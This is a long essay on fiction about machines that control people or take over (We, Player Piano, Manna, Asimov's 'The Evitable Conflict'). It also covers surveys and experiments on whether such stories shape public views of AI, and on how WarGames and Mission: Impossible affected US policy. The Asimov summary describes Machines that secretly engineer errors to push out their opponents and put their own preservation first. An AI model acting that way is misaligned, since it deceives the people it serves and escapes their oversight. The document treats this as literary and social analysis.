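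Before writing his own novel, Orwell reviewed Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, a Russian novel from around 1920. Its citizens have numbers for names and live in glass buildings, where anyone can see them except during permitted hours for sex. A timetable sets when they get up, eat and work. The narrator, D-503, designs a spaceship for the state and considers this life mathematically beautiful until he falls in love with a rebel. The government then introduces an operation that destroys the imagination with X-rays. After D-503 has the operation, he calmly watches the rebel being tortured. The novel ends with the revolt undecided and fighting continuing in part of the city.

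### Managers and engineers control work

Kurt Vonnegut worked at General Electric before he wrote *Player Piano* (1952). He later joked that he had "cheerfully ripped off" its plot from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and that Huxley had taken it from *We*. In the novel, engineers and managers rule America, having learned to run factories with hardly any workers while the rest of the country was at war. The elected president is a handsome figurehead. A computer called EPICAC XIV, which fills part of Carlsbad Caverns, determines how many refrigerators, door knobs and engineers the country needs. Other machines read everyone's test scores from punched cards and assign each person a job.

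People with low scores must choose between the army and a labour corps that mends roads. They are not poor, because the government's planning gives them a house, medical care and a full set of appliances. Vonnegut never suggests that a return to competition would produce more goods. Still, a visiting ruler, the Shah of Bratpuhr, keeps using his own language's word for "slaves" when his guides talk about "citizens". In one house he meets a woman whose washing machine has broken, and she does not mind washing by hand because it gives her something to do.

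Vonnegut assumes Scott's movement could deliver most of what it promised, and still thinks people would be miserable. He shows this best through Rudy Hertz, a machinist. Years earlier, engineers recorded the movements of Rudy's hands on tape and used the tape to run rows of lathes. Rudy was proud to be chosen, but once the factory's owners had his skill on tape, they no longer needed him. He now spends his time in a bar. There he puts a coin in a player piano for Paul Proteus, one of those engineers, and they watch the keys move as though a ghost were playing.

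People put up with this partly because they are comfortable and partly because the tests seem fair. Anyone can take them, and a machine has no favourites. The managers have reasons to conform too. Their company holds an annual retreat with team songs and contests, and managers who fall out of favour may lose their jobs to a machine. Bud Calhoun, a gifted inventor, designs a device that can do his job and is dismissed along with everyone else in his job grade.

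Paul, who runs the works in the town of Ilium, gradually turns against the system. A secret society makes him its leader, mainly for his famous name. Its members smash machines in several cities, but the uprising fails almost everywhere, and even in Ilium the destruction goes further than the leaders intended. By the end, some of the rebels are happily repairing a broken drinks machine. Lasher, the minister who planned the revolt, never expected to win and only wanted to put an objection on record. The ending is bleak because the people who destroyed the machines liked making and mending them and would probably build the same society again, which has little to do with the managers' strength.

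### Corporations control knowledge and goods

In Norman Jewison's film *Rollerball* (1975), set in 2018, governments have disappeared and a few corporations run the world. Each supplies something everyone needs, such as energy, food or housing. They have ended war and poverty, and they pacify the public with pills and rollerball, a violent game on skates and motorcycles. Bartholomew, who heads the Energy Corporation, says that corporate society takes care of everyone and asks them only "not to interfere with management decisions". His power comes from his ability to supply or withhold whatever people want. An executive has already taken the wife of Jonathan E., the game's greatest player, because he wanted her.

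Rollerball is supposed to teach people that individual effort is futile, but Jonathan has become too popular, so Bartholomew tells him to retire. Jonathan wants to know who made the decision. He tries to order books on the corporations' history, but a clerk tells him that the books are classified and computers have summarised them. So he travels to Geneva, where a central computer called Zero holds the world's records. The embarrassed librarian tells him that Zero has lost all its records of the thirteenth century. When Jonathan asks how corporations make their decisions, Zero gives circular answers, and the librarian kicks it.

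Zero resembles Wells's encyclopaedia without its safeguards. Wells wanted duplicates on several continents, while the corporations seem to have kept one collection and thrown away the books. The Party in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* must work constantly to change the past, but the corporations in *Rollerball* lose a century's records through carelessness, and apparently only the librarian is upset. Most people would never notice, since they have no reason to look anything up. Jonathan's former wife tells him that comfort is freedom when he says people gave up their freedom for comfort.

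Jonathan resists by continuing to play, without a programme or an organisation. The executives try to get him killed by removing penalties, then substitutions and the time limit, so the final match in New York can only end when one side is dead or helpless. Jonathan survives, spares the last opponent and scores, and the film ends with the crowd chanting his name. He has disproved what the game was meant to teach, but the corporations still own the food and the energy, and it is unclear what the crowd could do next.

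In Dave Eggers's *The Circle*, the controlling corporation is an internet company. It combines people's accounts under their real names, sells tiny cameras that anyone can put anywhere, and persuades politicians to broadcast their whole working day. Few of its users feel oppressed. Mae Holland, a new employee, agrees to wear a camera and enjoys having millions of viewers. When her former boyfriend Mercer tries to live out of sight, she demonstrates a new search tool by having her viewers find him, and he drives off a bridge to escape their drones. One of the founders asks Mae to help him break up the company, and she reports him. Mae is a more worrying citizen than Winston Smith because threats have little to do with her loyalty. She defends the system because it has given her friends, status and medical care for her father.

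### Owners of automation control income

In *Manna* (2003), Marshall Brain asks what happens to people when robots eliminate half of all jobs. The story begins with a program, also called Manna, that manages a fast-food restaurant. It gives workers one small instruction at a time through headsets, such as closing a till or fetching a cloth, and they confirm each step before it gives the next. Inexperienced people still do the cooking and cleaning, but at the speed the program sets. The restaurant's owner saves money, and other employers adopt similar systems. These systems begin to share information about workers, so someone who loses one job may be unable to get another.

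Robots that can see then replace the people in the headsets. Most people lose their wages, and that income goes to the robots' owners instead. The narrator, Jacob, ends up in a government dormitory built of terrafoam, a cheap fired clay. Robots put up the neighbouring block in a week. The residents eat, sleep and go for walks, but they have no money and other robots keep them from leaving. The owners can control the residents without torture because the residents depend on them for food and housing and have nothing to offer in return, not even work they could refuse to do.

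There is hardly any resistance in the dormitories, and Jacob gets out by luck. Two women bring him a catalogue for the Australia Project, a new society in which his father once bought him a share. Its members own the robots in common. Each member receives the same weekly allowance and decides how to spend it and what to do all day. The technology is at least as advanced and often more intrusive. Jacob receives a Vertebrane implant, which lets people read messages or walk around a virtual world with their eyes closed. One of the project's principles is that nothing is anonymous.

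The two halves of *Manna* therefore differ mainly in who owns the machines. Of the four stories, it explains the cause of the problem most clearly but offers the least convincing remedy. The Australia Project repeats much of the technocrats' plan, including equal incomes that do not depend on work and records of what everyone does. Brain assumes that common ownership makes constant monitoring harmless, but Orwell's Party also claims to own everything on behalf of the people. The project rescues only those who hold a share, so almost everyone stays in the dormitories.

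The same fear appears in a short conversation in Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965). The Reverend Mother, a member of a powerful religious order, tells the young hero Paul that people once handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this "only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". People revolted against the machines thousands of years before the story, and building one that imitates a human mind has been a religious crime ever since. Herbert does not describe how the machines' owners kept control. His characters still live under an emperor, noble families and a monopoly on space travel, so banning the machines evidently did not stop a few people from ruling the rest.

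### Stories in which no person is in charge

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people have lost control of their lives without anyone else gaining it. They live underground in separate rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, music and video calls at the touch of a button. A Central Committee announces the rules and can expel offenders to the surface, where they are expected to die. This resembles human control through a machine, but the committee mostly gives official approval to changes that would have happened anyway, and nobody understands the Machine as a whole any longer. The Machine has no goals of its own, so it has not taken over either. Kuno, who climbs to the surface without permission, cannot persuade even his mother that anything is wrong. Eventually the Machine breaks down, and everyone who depends on it dies.

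Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is harder to place, because the machines that run its world economy do have a goal and pursue it well. In 2052, each of Earth's four regions has one of these huge computers, called Machines. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, is worried about small errors, such as a steel surplus and a delayed canal. He suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, who oppose the Machines, are disobeying their instructions. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist and Asimov's regular heroine, works out that the Machines have allowed for this disobedience. They are causing the errors themselves to move the society's members out of positions where they could do damage. The Machines have extended Asimov's first law of robotics from individual people to humanity as a whole, and they protect themselves first because humanity would suffer without them.

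Scott would have recognised the job these Machines do. They balance production and consumption for everybody's benefit, and ordinary politics has become almost irrelevant. But they also remove the 100 directors, since engineers can no longer check the Machines' calculations and no owner collects the profits. This is a takeover in the sense that the Machines hold power. Its effect on everyone else fits neither kind of story, because people are safe and prosperous and, unlike the subjects of Colossus, do not know that they have lost control. The few who suffer lose a post or some money. Byerley is horrified when Calvin explains that the Machines are in control.

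In practice, a story of human control would differ very little from this one. If a few people could secretly alter the Machines' definition of harm to humanity, everyone else would receive the same sort of instructions from the same computers. Byerley could not detect the change from his economic reports, and neither could the people who lose their jobs. Asimov rules this out by making the law unbreakable.

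### Why there is no equivalent of the Terminator

Control stories have no image comparable to Cameron's metal skeleton. "Big Brother" comes closest, and it was familiar enough in January 1984 for Apple to base a television advertisement on it, nine months before *The Terminator* reached cinemas. In the advertisement, a huge face on a screen lectures rows of grey men until a woman throws a hammer through the screen. But people use the phrase mainly for surveillance, so it does not bring to mind Rudy Hertz in his bar or Jacob in his dormitory.

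One likely reason is that the people in charge are hard to see. Winston never learns whether Big Brother exists, the president in *Player Piano* has no power, and Jonathan E. travels to Geneva without finding out who makes decisions. The owners in *Manna* barely appear. Some later works, such as the film *Mountainhead* (2025), put rich technology owners at the centre, but they look like any other businessmen. The machines are also hard to illustrate, because each author invents a different one and it usually works as intended. A working telescreen, for example, looks like a television on a wall. Most of these control stories also had no sequels, while sequels kept Skynet familiar to audiences. All this is inference from a small number of works.

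Brain uses a similar idea in his novel *Manna*, where nobody thought of the restaurant software as a robot because it was only a program on a personal computer. People had learned from films to expect robots that looked like C-3PO, the golden android in *Star Wars*, and they were still waiting for one when the software was already giving them orders through their headsets.

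## Do these stories change what the public believes about AI?

Few studies test whether a film or story changes anyone's view of AI, and a well-known experiment on "killer robots" found no effect on the public as a whole. Many people still assume that the public fears AI because it has seen *The Terminator*, and that films have misled real audiences much as they misled the characters in *Manna*. Surveys clearly show that people know the Terminator, but whether science fiction fans think differently about AI depends on the question.

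### Knowing the Terminator and believing in him

In a survey published in 2019 by the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's society of computer scientists, the Terminator was the best-known AI machine from science fiction. 76% of respondents recognised the name, according to Hermann, in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction*. She writes that even people who have never seen the films find it hard to avoid them, because politicians and conference speakers keep mentioning them. The other two of the three best-known machines, also named in the society's headline, are on the heroes' side: R2-D2, the helpful little robot in *Star Wars*, and K.I.T.T., the talking car in *Knight Rider*.

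For the same project, the Allensbach polling institute asked Germans whether they perceived AI machines as male or female. The Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Umfrage* (2019) reported that they perceived them as male, although most voice assistants come with a woman's voice. The Terminator may have contributed to this perception, and so may the fact that men build most computers.

Far fewer Germans expect a machine takeover than know the Terminator. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a survey of 1,004 people by the country's digital industry association, 20% thought machines would one day rule the world. A quarter expected AI to disappoint and never work properly. The two surveys questioned different people a year apart, so they can't show how many people both know the Terminator and expect machines to rule. But even if everyone who expected machine rule knew the Terminator, they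 would be only about a quarter of the people who knew it.

American figures show a similar gap. CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) asked 1,021 adults by telephone to choose the best film about AI from a list. *I, Robot* won with 27%, ahead of *The Terminator* with 18%. About four in five had seen at least one of the films, most of which show machines that harm people. Yet only 15% of the sample called the effort to advance AI dangerous, while 53% called it important. Asked whether human or artificial intelligence was the greater threat to humanity, two in three chose human intelligence and 30% chose AI.

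Some people seemed to have the film plots in mind. While 68% wanted every device with AI to have an off button, 15% thought this was pointless because the machines would turn themselves back on. The poll also asked where people would hide from a robot army, and 14% said they would welcome their new robot overlords, so respondents may not have taken every question seriously.

In the British survey *Scary Robots*, Cave and colleagues asked people whether they had come across each of eight statements about AI in the media or in conversation. People then rated each statement from 1 to 10, first from concerned to excited and then from unlikely to likely. The table counts the three lowest scores on the first scale as "concerned" and the three highest on the second as "likely".

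| Statement about AI | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence: it replaces people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Ease: it makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Dominance: it strengthens our military power | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Alienation: we prefer its company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 18% |
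| Immortality: it lets us live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Gratification: it becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Hearing a story many times doesn't seem to be the main reason people worry about it. Alienation concerned as many people as obsolescence, although far fewer had heard of it. Inhumanity was the least familiar fear, and it still concerned 38%. People can evidently dislike an idea the first time someone describes it. The comparison between alienation and obsolescence is a little weaker than it looks because the wording of the two statements overlapped, as Cave and colleagues acknowledge.

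The survey also found that people with less education and lower incomes were less likely to have heard of an AI uprising (39%) than better-off people (47%). Cave and colleagues found this surprising. It fits poorly with the view that tabloids spread the idea through their pictures of the Terminator.

Before showing the statements, Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. This is poor evidence that fiction has no influence, because the question did not ask where people's ideas came from, and people often forget. A quarter of the answers described AI as robots. Cave and colleagues attribute this partly to films, which usually give AI a body, and partly to the real overlap between robotics and AI. Fiction may therefore affect what people picture when they hear the term,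 even if they never mention a film.

### What fans of science fiction think

Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee (2017), in *Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a representative survey of 1,541 American adults. About a quarter reported a high level of fear of autonomous robots and AI. Exposure to science fiction predicted this fear, as did demographic traits. People who feared robots also tended to fear other things, such as loneliness and unemployment.

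Three years later, another American survey seemed to point the other way. The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reported that 67% of people who often watched science fiction said the country should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who never watched it. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society. The National Opinion Research Center interviewed 1,900 adults online for the survey in March 2020. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found the result fascinating because films so often portray AI negatively.

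The two surveys do not necessarily conflict. One measured fear of autonomous robots and the other measured support for developing AI, and someone who enjoys reading about technology could easily feel both. The Delaware survey also found that 63% of people who used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa supported developing AI, compared with 51% of people who didn't. The gap between viewers and non-viewers of science fiction was also 12 points. An interest in gadgets could lead the same person to buy a smart speaker, watch *Star Trek* and support AI research, without any of these causing the others.

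The kind of fiction and how seriously the audience takes it also matter. Karim Nader and colleagues (2022), in *Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence through Entertainment Media*, used focus groups and an online survey of Americans. Respondents who found the AI in films and series realistic were more likely to imagine AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or watches people. Control stories are largely about jobs and surveillance, so this suggests that popular entertainment supports the takeover picture more. However, people who already expect a robot apocalypse may find films about one realistic because of that belief.

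Opinions about who should have AI are harder to connect with stories. In the Delaware survey, 61% trusted technology companies to develop and use AI, and 60% trusted the military, but only 35% trusted the federal government. If *The Circle* had shaped these opinions, trust in technology companies would presumably be lower. Brewer guessed that the distrust of government reflected a general distrust of Washington and of the president at the time, so it may have little to do with Orwell.

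### Years of exposure, or a worry that was already there

Fiction might shape beliefs slowly, through what George Gerbner of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues called cultivation. In the 1960s and 1970s, they argued that television shapes people's picture of the world over many years by repeating the same kinds of events. Violence was far more common on American television than in real life, and they found that heavy viewers gave higher estimates of their own chance of encountering violence than light viewers did.

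The theory applies easily to AI. Most people can check a film's picture of marriage or office work against their own lives, but nobody has any experience of superintelligence. If many films show machines turning on their makers, viewers may come to think machines normally do this, perhaps without remembering any particular film that persuaded them.

Cultivation is difficult to test for the same reason. If almost everyone has absorbed the Terminator story, researchers have no unexposed group to compare them with. Gerbner's findings had a different problem. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald (1979) surveyed people in Toronto and found, as he had, that heavy television viewers were more afraid of crime. But heavy viewers were also more likely to live in high-crime areas, and once the researchers accounted for this, the overall link with television disappeared.

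Something similar could explain the link between science fiction and fear of robots. People who worry a lot may choose frightening films, or remember them better. Liang and Lee's finding that fear of robots went with fear of loneliness and unemployment fits this explanation. The political scientist Carpenter (2013) argued in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* that American films and series contain many kinds of lethal robot, some of them not apocalyptic at all, so the existence of such films cannot explain why the uprising became the politically important image. She suspected that this image became important because people were already uneasy about machines that kill.

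The pattern of opposition to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, supports her to some extent. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that opposition was most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military, and was strong on both the far left and the far right. Soldiers and well-informed civilians have other sources of knowledge about weapons, so films alone are unlikely to explain why they objected most, although they may watch the same films as everyone else.

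Differences between age groups fit more than one explanation. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,003 people in Germany, 27% saw AI mainly as a danger and 69% mainly as an opportunity. The share who saw danger rose steadily with age, from 17% of people under 30 to 37% of those aged 65 and over. Older people may worry more because they have had more years of frightening films, as a supporter of cultivation theory could argue, or because they have less experience of AI at work and more doubts about new technology in general. All the surveys above questioned people only once, so they can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to see whether the films or the worry came first.

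### The experiment on killer robots

An experiment can get around this problem because researchers randomly assign what people see. In their 2018 study *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No*, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the effect of science fiction on opinions about autonomous weapons. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and people who favour developing them accuse the campaigners of frightening the public with ideas from films.

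In Good Authority, Young and Carpenter describe a survey that asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, several of which featured killer robots. A random half answered these questions before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, and the other half answered them afterwards. Psychologists use the term "priming" for bringing a subject to mind just before people give an opinion. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference.

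Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole, which is the "no" in the title. The "yes" refers to people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and their opposition was stronger when the questions about films came first. Young and Carpenter concluded that a passing mention of the Terminator has little influence on someone who isn't already immersed in such stories.

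Their results are weaker evidence about the effects of the films. The experiment randomized the order of the questions but not how much science fiction people had watched, so fans might have differed from everyone else before they saw their first film. The stronger response to the reminder is better evidence of an effect, but it appeared only among the keenest fans, and it is less reliable because they were a small part of the sample. A reminder also takes only a minute or two, while cultivation theory is about decades of viewing. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that campaigners can scare the public with a word, but much weaker evidence against a slow influence that most of the sample might have shared.

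Carpenter had also found in earlier research that support for a ban did not change when the question mentioned the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" instead of a campaign against fully autonomous weapons. The term did seem to affect how the media covered the campaign. In the later experiment, few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words, and most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons. Films may still have introduced some of them to the subject, but nothing in their answers suggests that they were simply repeating a plot.

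### Showing people a whole film

Young and Carpenter reminded people of films they had already seen, but Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, showed people a film and measured what changed. They randomly assigned students to watch either *Robot and Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief with slight dementia who befriends his care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy about a man who claims to have built a time machine. Both films are science fiction and almost equally long, but only the first has a robot. After the researchers excluded students who already knew about one of the films or missed the second session, 56 remained, with an average age of 21.

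The students then answered questions on five-point scales about how clear an idea they had of what a humanlike robot could do for elderly people, how well such a robot fitted their own principles, and whether they would use one for themselves or their relatives. They answered the same questions again online about two weeks later.

Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* scored a full point higher on clarity, a large difference on a five-point scale. But their average willingness to use a robot was only 0.16 points higher, with a standard error of 0.25, so that difference could easily have arisen by chance. Two weeks later, the gap in clarity was still 0.97 points and the gap in willingness was 0.12.

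Appel and colleagues were more hopeful about an indirect effect, in which clarity is linked to willingness through personal principles. Each additional point of clarity was associated with a score 0.38 points higher on the personal principles scale, and each point on that scale was associated with 0.79 points more willingness. If the film raises clarity by one point, the estimated increase in willingness is about 0.30 points (0.38 × 0.79). The researchers' statistical test gave a likely range of 0.07 to 0.70.

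The calculation is correct, but only its first step is experimental. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the robot film, but not how clear an idea students had of robots or how well robots suited their principles. Someone who already liked robots might give high scores on all three scales. Appel and colleagues also suggest that a clearer idea of a technology can put some people off it, which would explain why the overall effect was so small. They acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect that effect, and that a film about dangerous human pride might have produced more negative results.

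The best-supported effect in this experiment is therefore on what people understand, or believe they understand. A viewer of *The Terminator* might likewise come away with a vivid idea of how a military computer could start a war, but no firmer opinion about whether one will. Audiences may also be careful about what they take from unusual settings. Appel and colleagues cite research by Rapp and colleagues, who put the same information into different stories. Readers used it to answer questions about the real world, but less often when it came from a fantastic story than from an ordinary one.

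Neither experiment used a story about people controlling others through machines. The closest research is on dystopian fiction, which shows an oppressive future society, often a dictatorship. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with such stories, including *The Hunger Games*, in which a rich capital rules poor districts and makes their children fight to the death on television. People who had seen or read these stories were more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Their trust in their own government did not fall.

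The remedy in *The Hunger Games* is revolt against the rulers, and in the experiments its audience became more willing to approve of revolt against injustice. A story about a few people who rule through AI might have the same effect, but the rulers in *The Hunger Games* rely much more on soldiers and hunger than on machines. The experiments also don't show whether the audience came to think such a society more likely. Experiments on whether attention to one AI risk crowds out attention to another mostly use arguments or news instead of stories, so they address a separate question.

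### News and everyday use

People also read about AI in the news, and by 2026 many of them used AI themselves. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites an American survey in which 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. It is hard to tell how much of that information came from fiction, because television and social media also carry news and other nonfiction.

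*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found that AI coverage became much more common after 2009. Coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but worries about losing control of AI, about ethics and about jobs grew in the later years. *The Terminator* introduced Skynet in 1984, so if the film had set the tone of newspaper coverage, these worries should have grown much earlier. Rapid progress in the technology explains the timing better, though a newspaper's articles are only a rough guide to what its readers think, and a rougher one to what the wider public thinks.

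Their study ends before chatbots became popular. By 2026, much of the public had tried AI. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), 58% of people aged 16 and over said they used AI at work or privately, and 34% used it at least once a week. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of American adults had used it to research topics they were curious about. If people rely on films because they lack experience with AI, the films' influence and the public's fear should both have weakened as people came to know real systems.

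Fear does not seem to have weakened. In the same poll, Quinnipiac University found more concern than excitement about AI and low trust in it. The share of Germans who see AI mainly as a danger had risen by four percentage points since the previous survey, and the share who see it as an opportunity had fallen by five. In 2020, Americans who used voice assistants were more favourable to AI than those who didn't, but wider use has apparently not made whole populations calmer about it.

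Part of the reason may be that people now worry about things they expect to happen. In a poll of 2,064 American adults in May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 18% expected it to increase them and 17% expected no effect. In the British survey, too, the statement about obsolescence was one of the two that concerned most people. Vonnegut and Brain wrote about this fear, but someone whose employer has just bought an AI system can feel it without having read *Player Piano*. The Quinnipiac poll likewise found concerns about AI at work, in politics and in the military, and about the data centres that run it. News and conversation are at least as likely as fiction to have made people think about those subjects.

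Carpenter's experiment and the film study by Appel and colleagues both predate this change. Their participants had much less experience talking to machines, so they had less to compare a film with. Fiction may now influence people less, because they can compare it with a chatbot that helps them write letters, or more, because a machine that answers in fluent sentences makes HAL 9000 more believable.

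### Countries with friendlier robots

If frightening films make people afraid of AI, countries whose fiction has friendlier robots should be less afraid. The usual example is Japan, whose most famous fictional robots include Astro Boy, who protects people, and Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a schoolboy. Cave and colleagues note that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive than the British about AI as a friend. In their own survey, the idea that AI might become the perfect friend concerned 30% of respondents and excited only 11%.

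Kelley and colleagues cite the 2019 World Risk Poll, in which 41% of people expected AI mostly to help their country over the next twenty years and 30% expected mostly harm. Answers were more favourable in Asia than in the West.

The Japanese may be less positive about robots than their reputation suggests. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) gave a questionnaire about negative attitudes towards robots to 467 people from seven countries. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the Japanese participants were not especially positive, and they were less positive than the Americans. They were concerned about how robots would affect society. Bartneck and colleagues suggested that people who see more robots, real or fictional, may know more about their shortcomings. The sample was small for a comparison of seven countries, and some participants belonged to an online community of people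 who owned a robot dog, so the study does not settle what the Japanese public thinks. It does show how much the answer can depend on the question, since someone may like the idea of a robot companion and still worry about a society full of robots.

In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries published in 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. Japan's result was much closer to the American figure than to the Chinese one. If friendly fictional robots were the main cause of optimism about AI, Japan should be close to the top.

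Takeover stories are popular in China too. *Terminator Genisys* earned more in Chinese cinemas than in American ones. In *The Wandering Earth* (2019), one of China's most successful films, a computer called MOSS, with a red camera eye like HAL's, decides to abandon the Earth and tries to stop the heroes from saving it. Evidently, many Chinese people watch films about frightening machines and stay optimistic about AI. A study of how often each country's fiction shows hostile machines might still find a difference, but a few famous titles aren't enough to establish one.

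These countries differ in many other ways. China's economy grew very quickly while its people adopted new technology, so they may associate technology with growth. Japan has an ageing population and a shortage of workers, which makes care robots more attractive and losing a job less frightening. Some writers credit Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, in which objects can have spirits. Kelley and colleagues add that governments' plans to promote AI may affect public opinion. Where people can't safely criticise the government, some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology it supports.

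Some of the difference comes from how the surveys were done. Kelley and colleagues questioned 10,005 people online in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria. They warn that online panels represent the population less well where fewer people have internet access, and that the panels in poorer countries contain too many city dwellers. Panel respondents in India are also known for giving answers they think will please. People who live in cities, use the internet a lot and want to please will probably sound optimistic about AI regardless of the science fiction they watch.

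## Have these stories changed what governments, armies and AI companies do?

A film could affect policy by influencing one national leader, even if it leaves most of its audience unmoved. Officials, generals and company founders often mention science fiction when they explain their actions, but people also mention films to liven up a speech or justify a decision they have already made. A story is more likely to have caused a decision if it came first, if the decision fits what happens in it, and if the people involved were not about to make that decision for other reasons. By this standard, the strongest example in government is Ronald Reagan's viewing of *WarGames*, though the film probably hastened or widened a policy revision that officials would have made anyway.

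### President Reagan and *WarGames*

Reagan watched the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what followed in *Dark Territory*. The next Wednesday, Reagan met his national security staff, 16 members of Congress and General John Vessey, the country's highest military officer, to discuss a new nuclear missile and arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his notes, asked whether anyone else had seen the film, and told them the plot at length. Then he asked Vessey, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Memos, working groups and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), a national policy on the security of telecommunications and computers.

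Kaplan drew on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library, according to his article *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016). These sources are good evidence that Reagan asked the question and got that answer, but it is harder to credit the film with everything that happened in the next fifteen months.

The CIA's files contain a September 1983 draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a covering note by a CIA official. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a November 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August 1983, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from a draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.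 The official remarked that adding "automated information systems", meaning computers, changed the directive's scope significantly, and that the NSA's new role was controversial.

The timing supports Kaplan's account, as does the addition of computers, which Reagan had asked about. But officials might have revised a nearly six-year-old policy anyway, and the note mentions neither the film nor the president's question. The White House's final *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) gives other reasons: the rapid growth of microelectronics, the merging of telecommunications with computing, and foreign powers' ability to exploit both. A formal directive would be unlikely to cite a film, so the omission proves little. The film may have persuaded the White House to include computers, or officials may have used the president's interest to get something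 they already wanted.

Some of them had known about the problem for years. In 1967 Willis Ware, head of computer science at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the air force, warned that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network and move around in it. While writing *WarGames*, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes doubted that a military computer would be open to public telephone lines, so they asked Ware. He told them that some officers liked to work from home at the weekend and left a connection open. Ware had helped to design that computer's software, as Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton. The film therefore brought an expert's warning to the president. Vessey could confirm it within a week because he asked Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the NSA. NSDD-145 later made the holder of Latham's post chairman of the committee that would develop the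 detailed rules.

The directive also addressed only the boy's break-in. It didn't cover how much authority a computer should have, which is the part of *WarGames* that resembles a takeover story.

The directive, which a film about a dangerous computer had helped to produce, made the NSA's director the national manager for the security of government systems. Private companies would receive encouragement, advice and, where appropriate, assistance. Kaplan describes the directive more broadly, as putting the NSA in charge of securing every computer network in the United States. Civil liberties advocates in Congress thought it went too far, because the law forbade the NSA to spy on Americans. Critics saw it as the beginning of human control through machines, and Kaplan's interviewer at Wharton called it "a little bit of Big Brother". Congress had the arrangement rewritten, and senior politicians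 then lost interest in the subject for about a dozen years.

Members of Congress watched *WarGames* too. A 1983 hearing on computer security opened with the scene in which the hero changes his school grades. Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law* quotes Representative Dan Glickman as saying he had heard it was "quite realistic". Hackcurio's *Hacker Depictions* adds that legislators screened the film while preparing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

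But real hackers were also in the news. The 414s, young people who named their group after Milwaukee's telephone area code, had been breaking into computers, and BRG's *Nervous System* presents their case as the origin of the law. After the hearings, members proposed six bills that failed, but Congress included ideas from them in a broader crime act in 1984, which it amended two years later. A ban on unauthorised access fits both the film and the 414s, and both came to public attention in the same year, so neither the ban nor the dates show which mattered more. The film clearly helped legislators explain the problem. The claim that it led to the law is much weaker than the claim about Reagan, who named the film when he asked his question, before the hearings.

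### President Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The Associated Press reported a similar episode in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

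Reed was in the room, so he is a good witness to Biden's reaction, but he did not say that the film led to the order. Biden had met the heads of AI companies in May, before the film opened in July, and seven companies made voluntary commitments on safety testing at the White House nine days after its American release. The order continued this work by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their test results to the government.

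The order also asked for guidance on labelling content made by AI. This could be a response to the Entity, which falsifies what people see on their screens. But according to the same report, Biden had also seen fake AI pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard how a program can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech, so he had reasons apart from the film to worry about fakes. At most, the film added to a concern that was already producing policy. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

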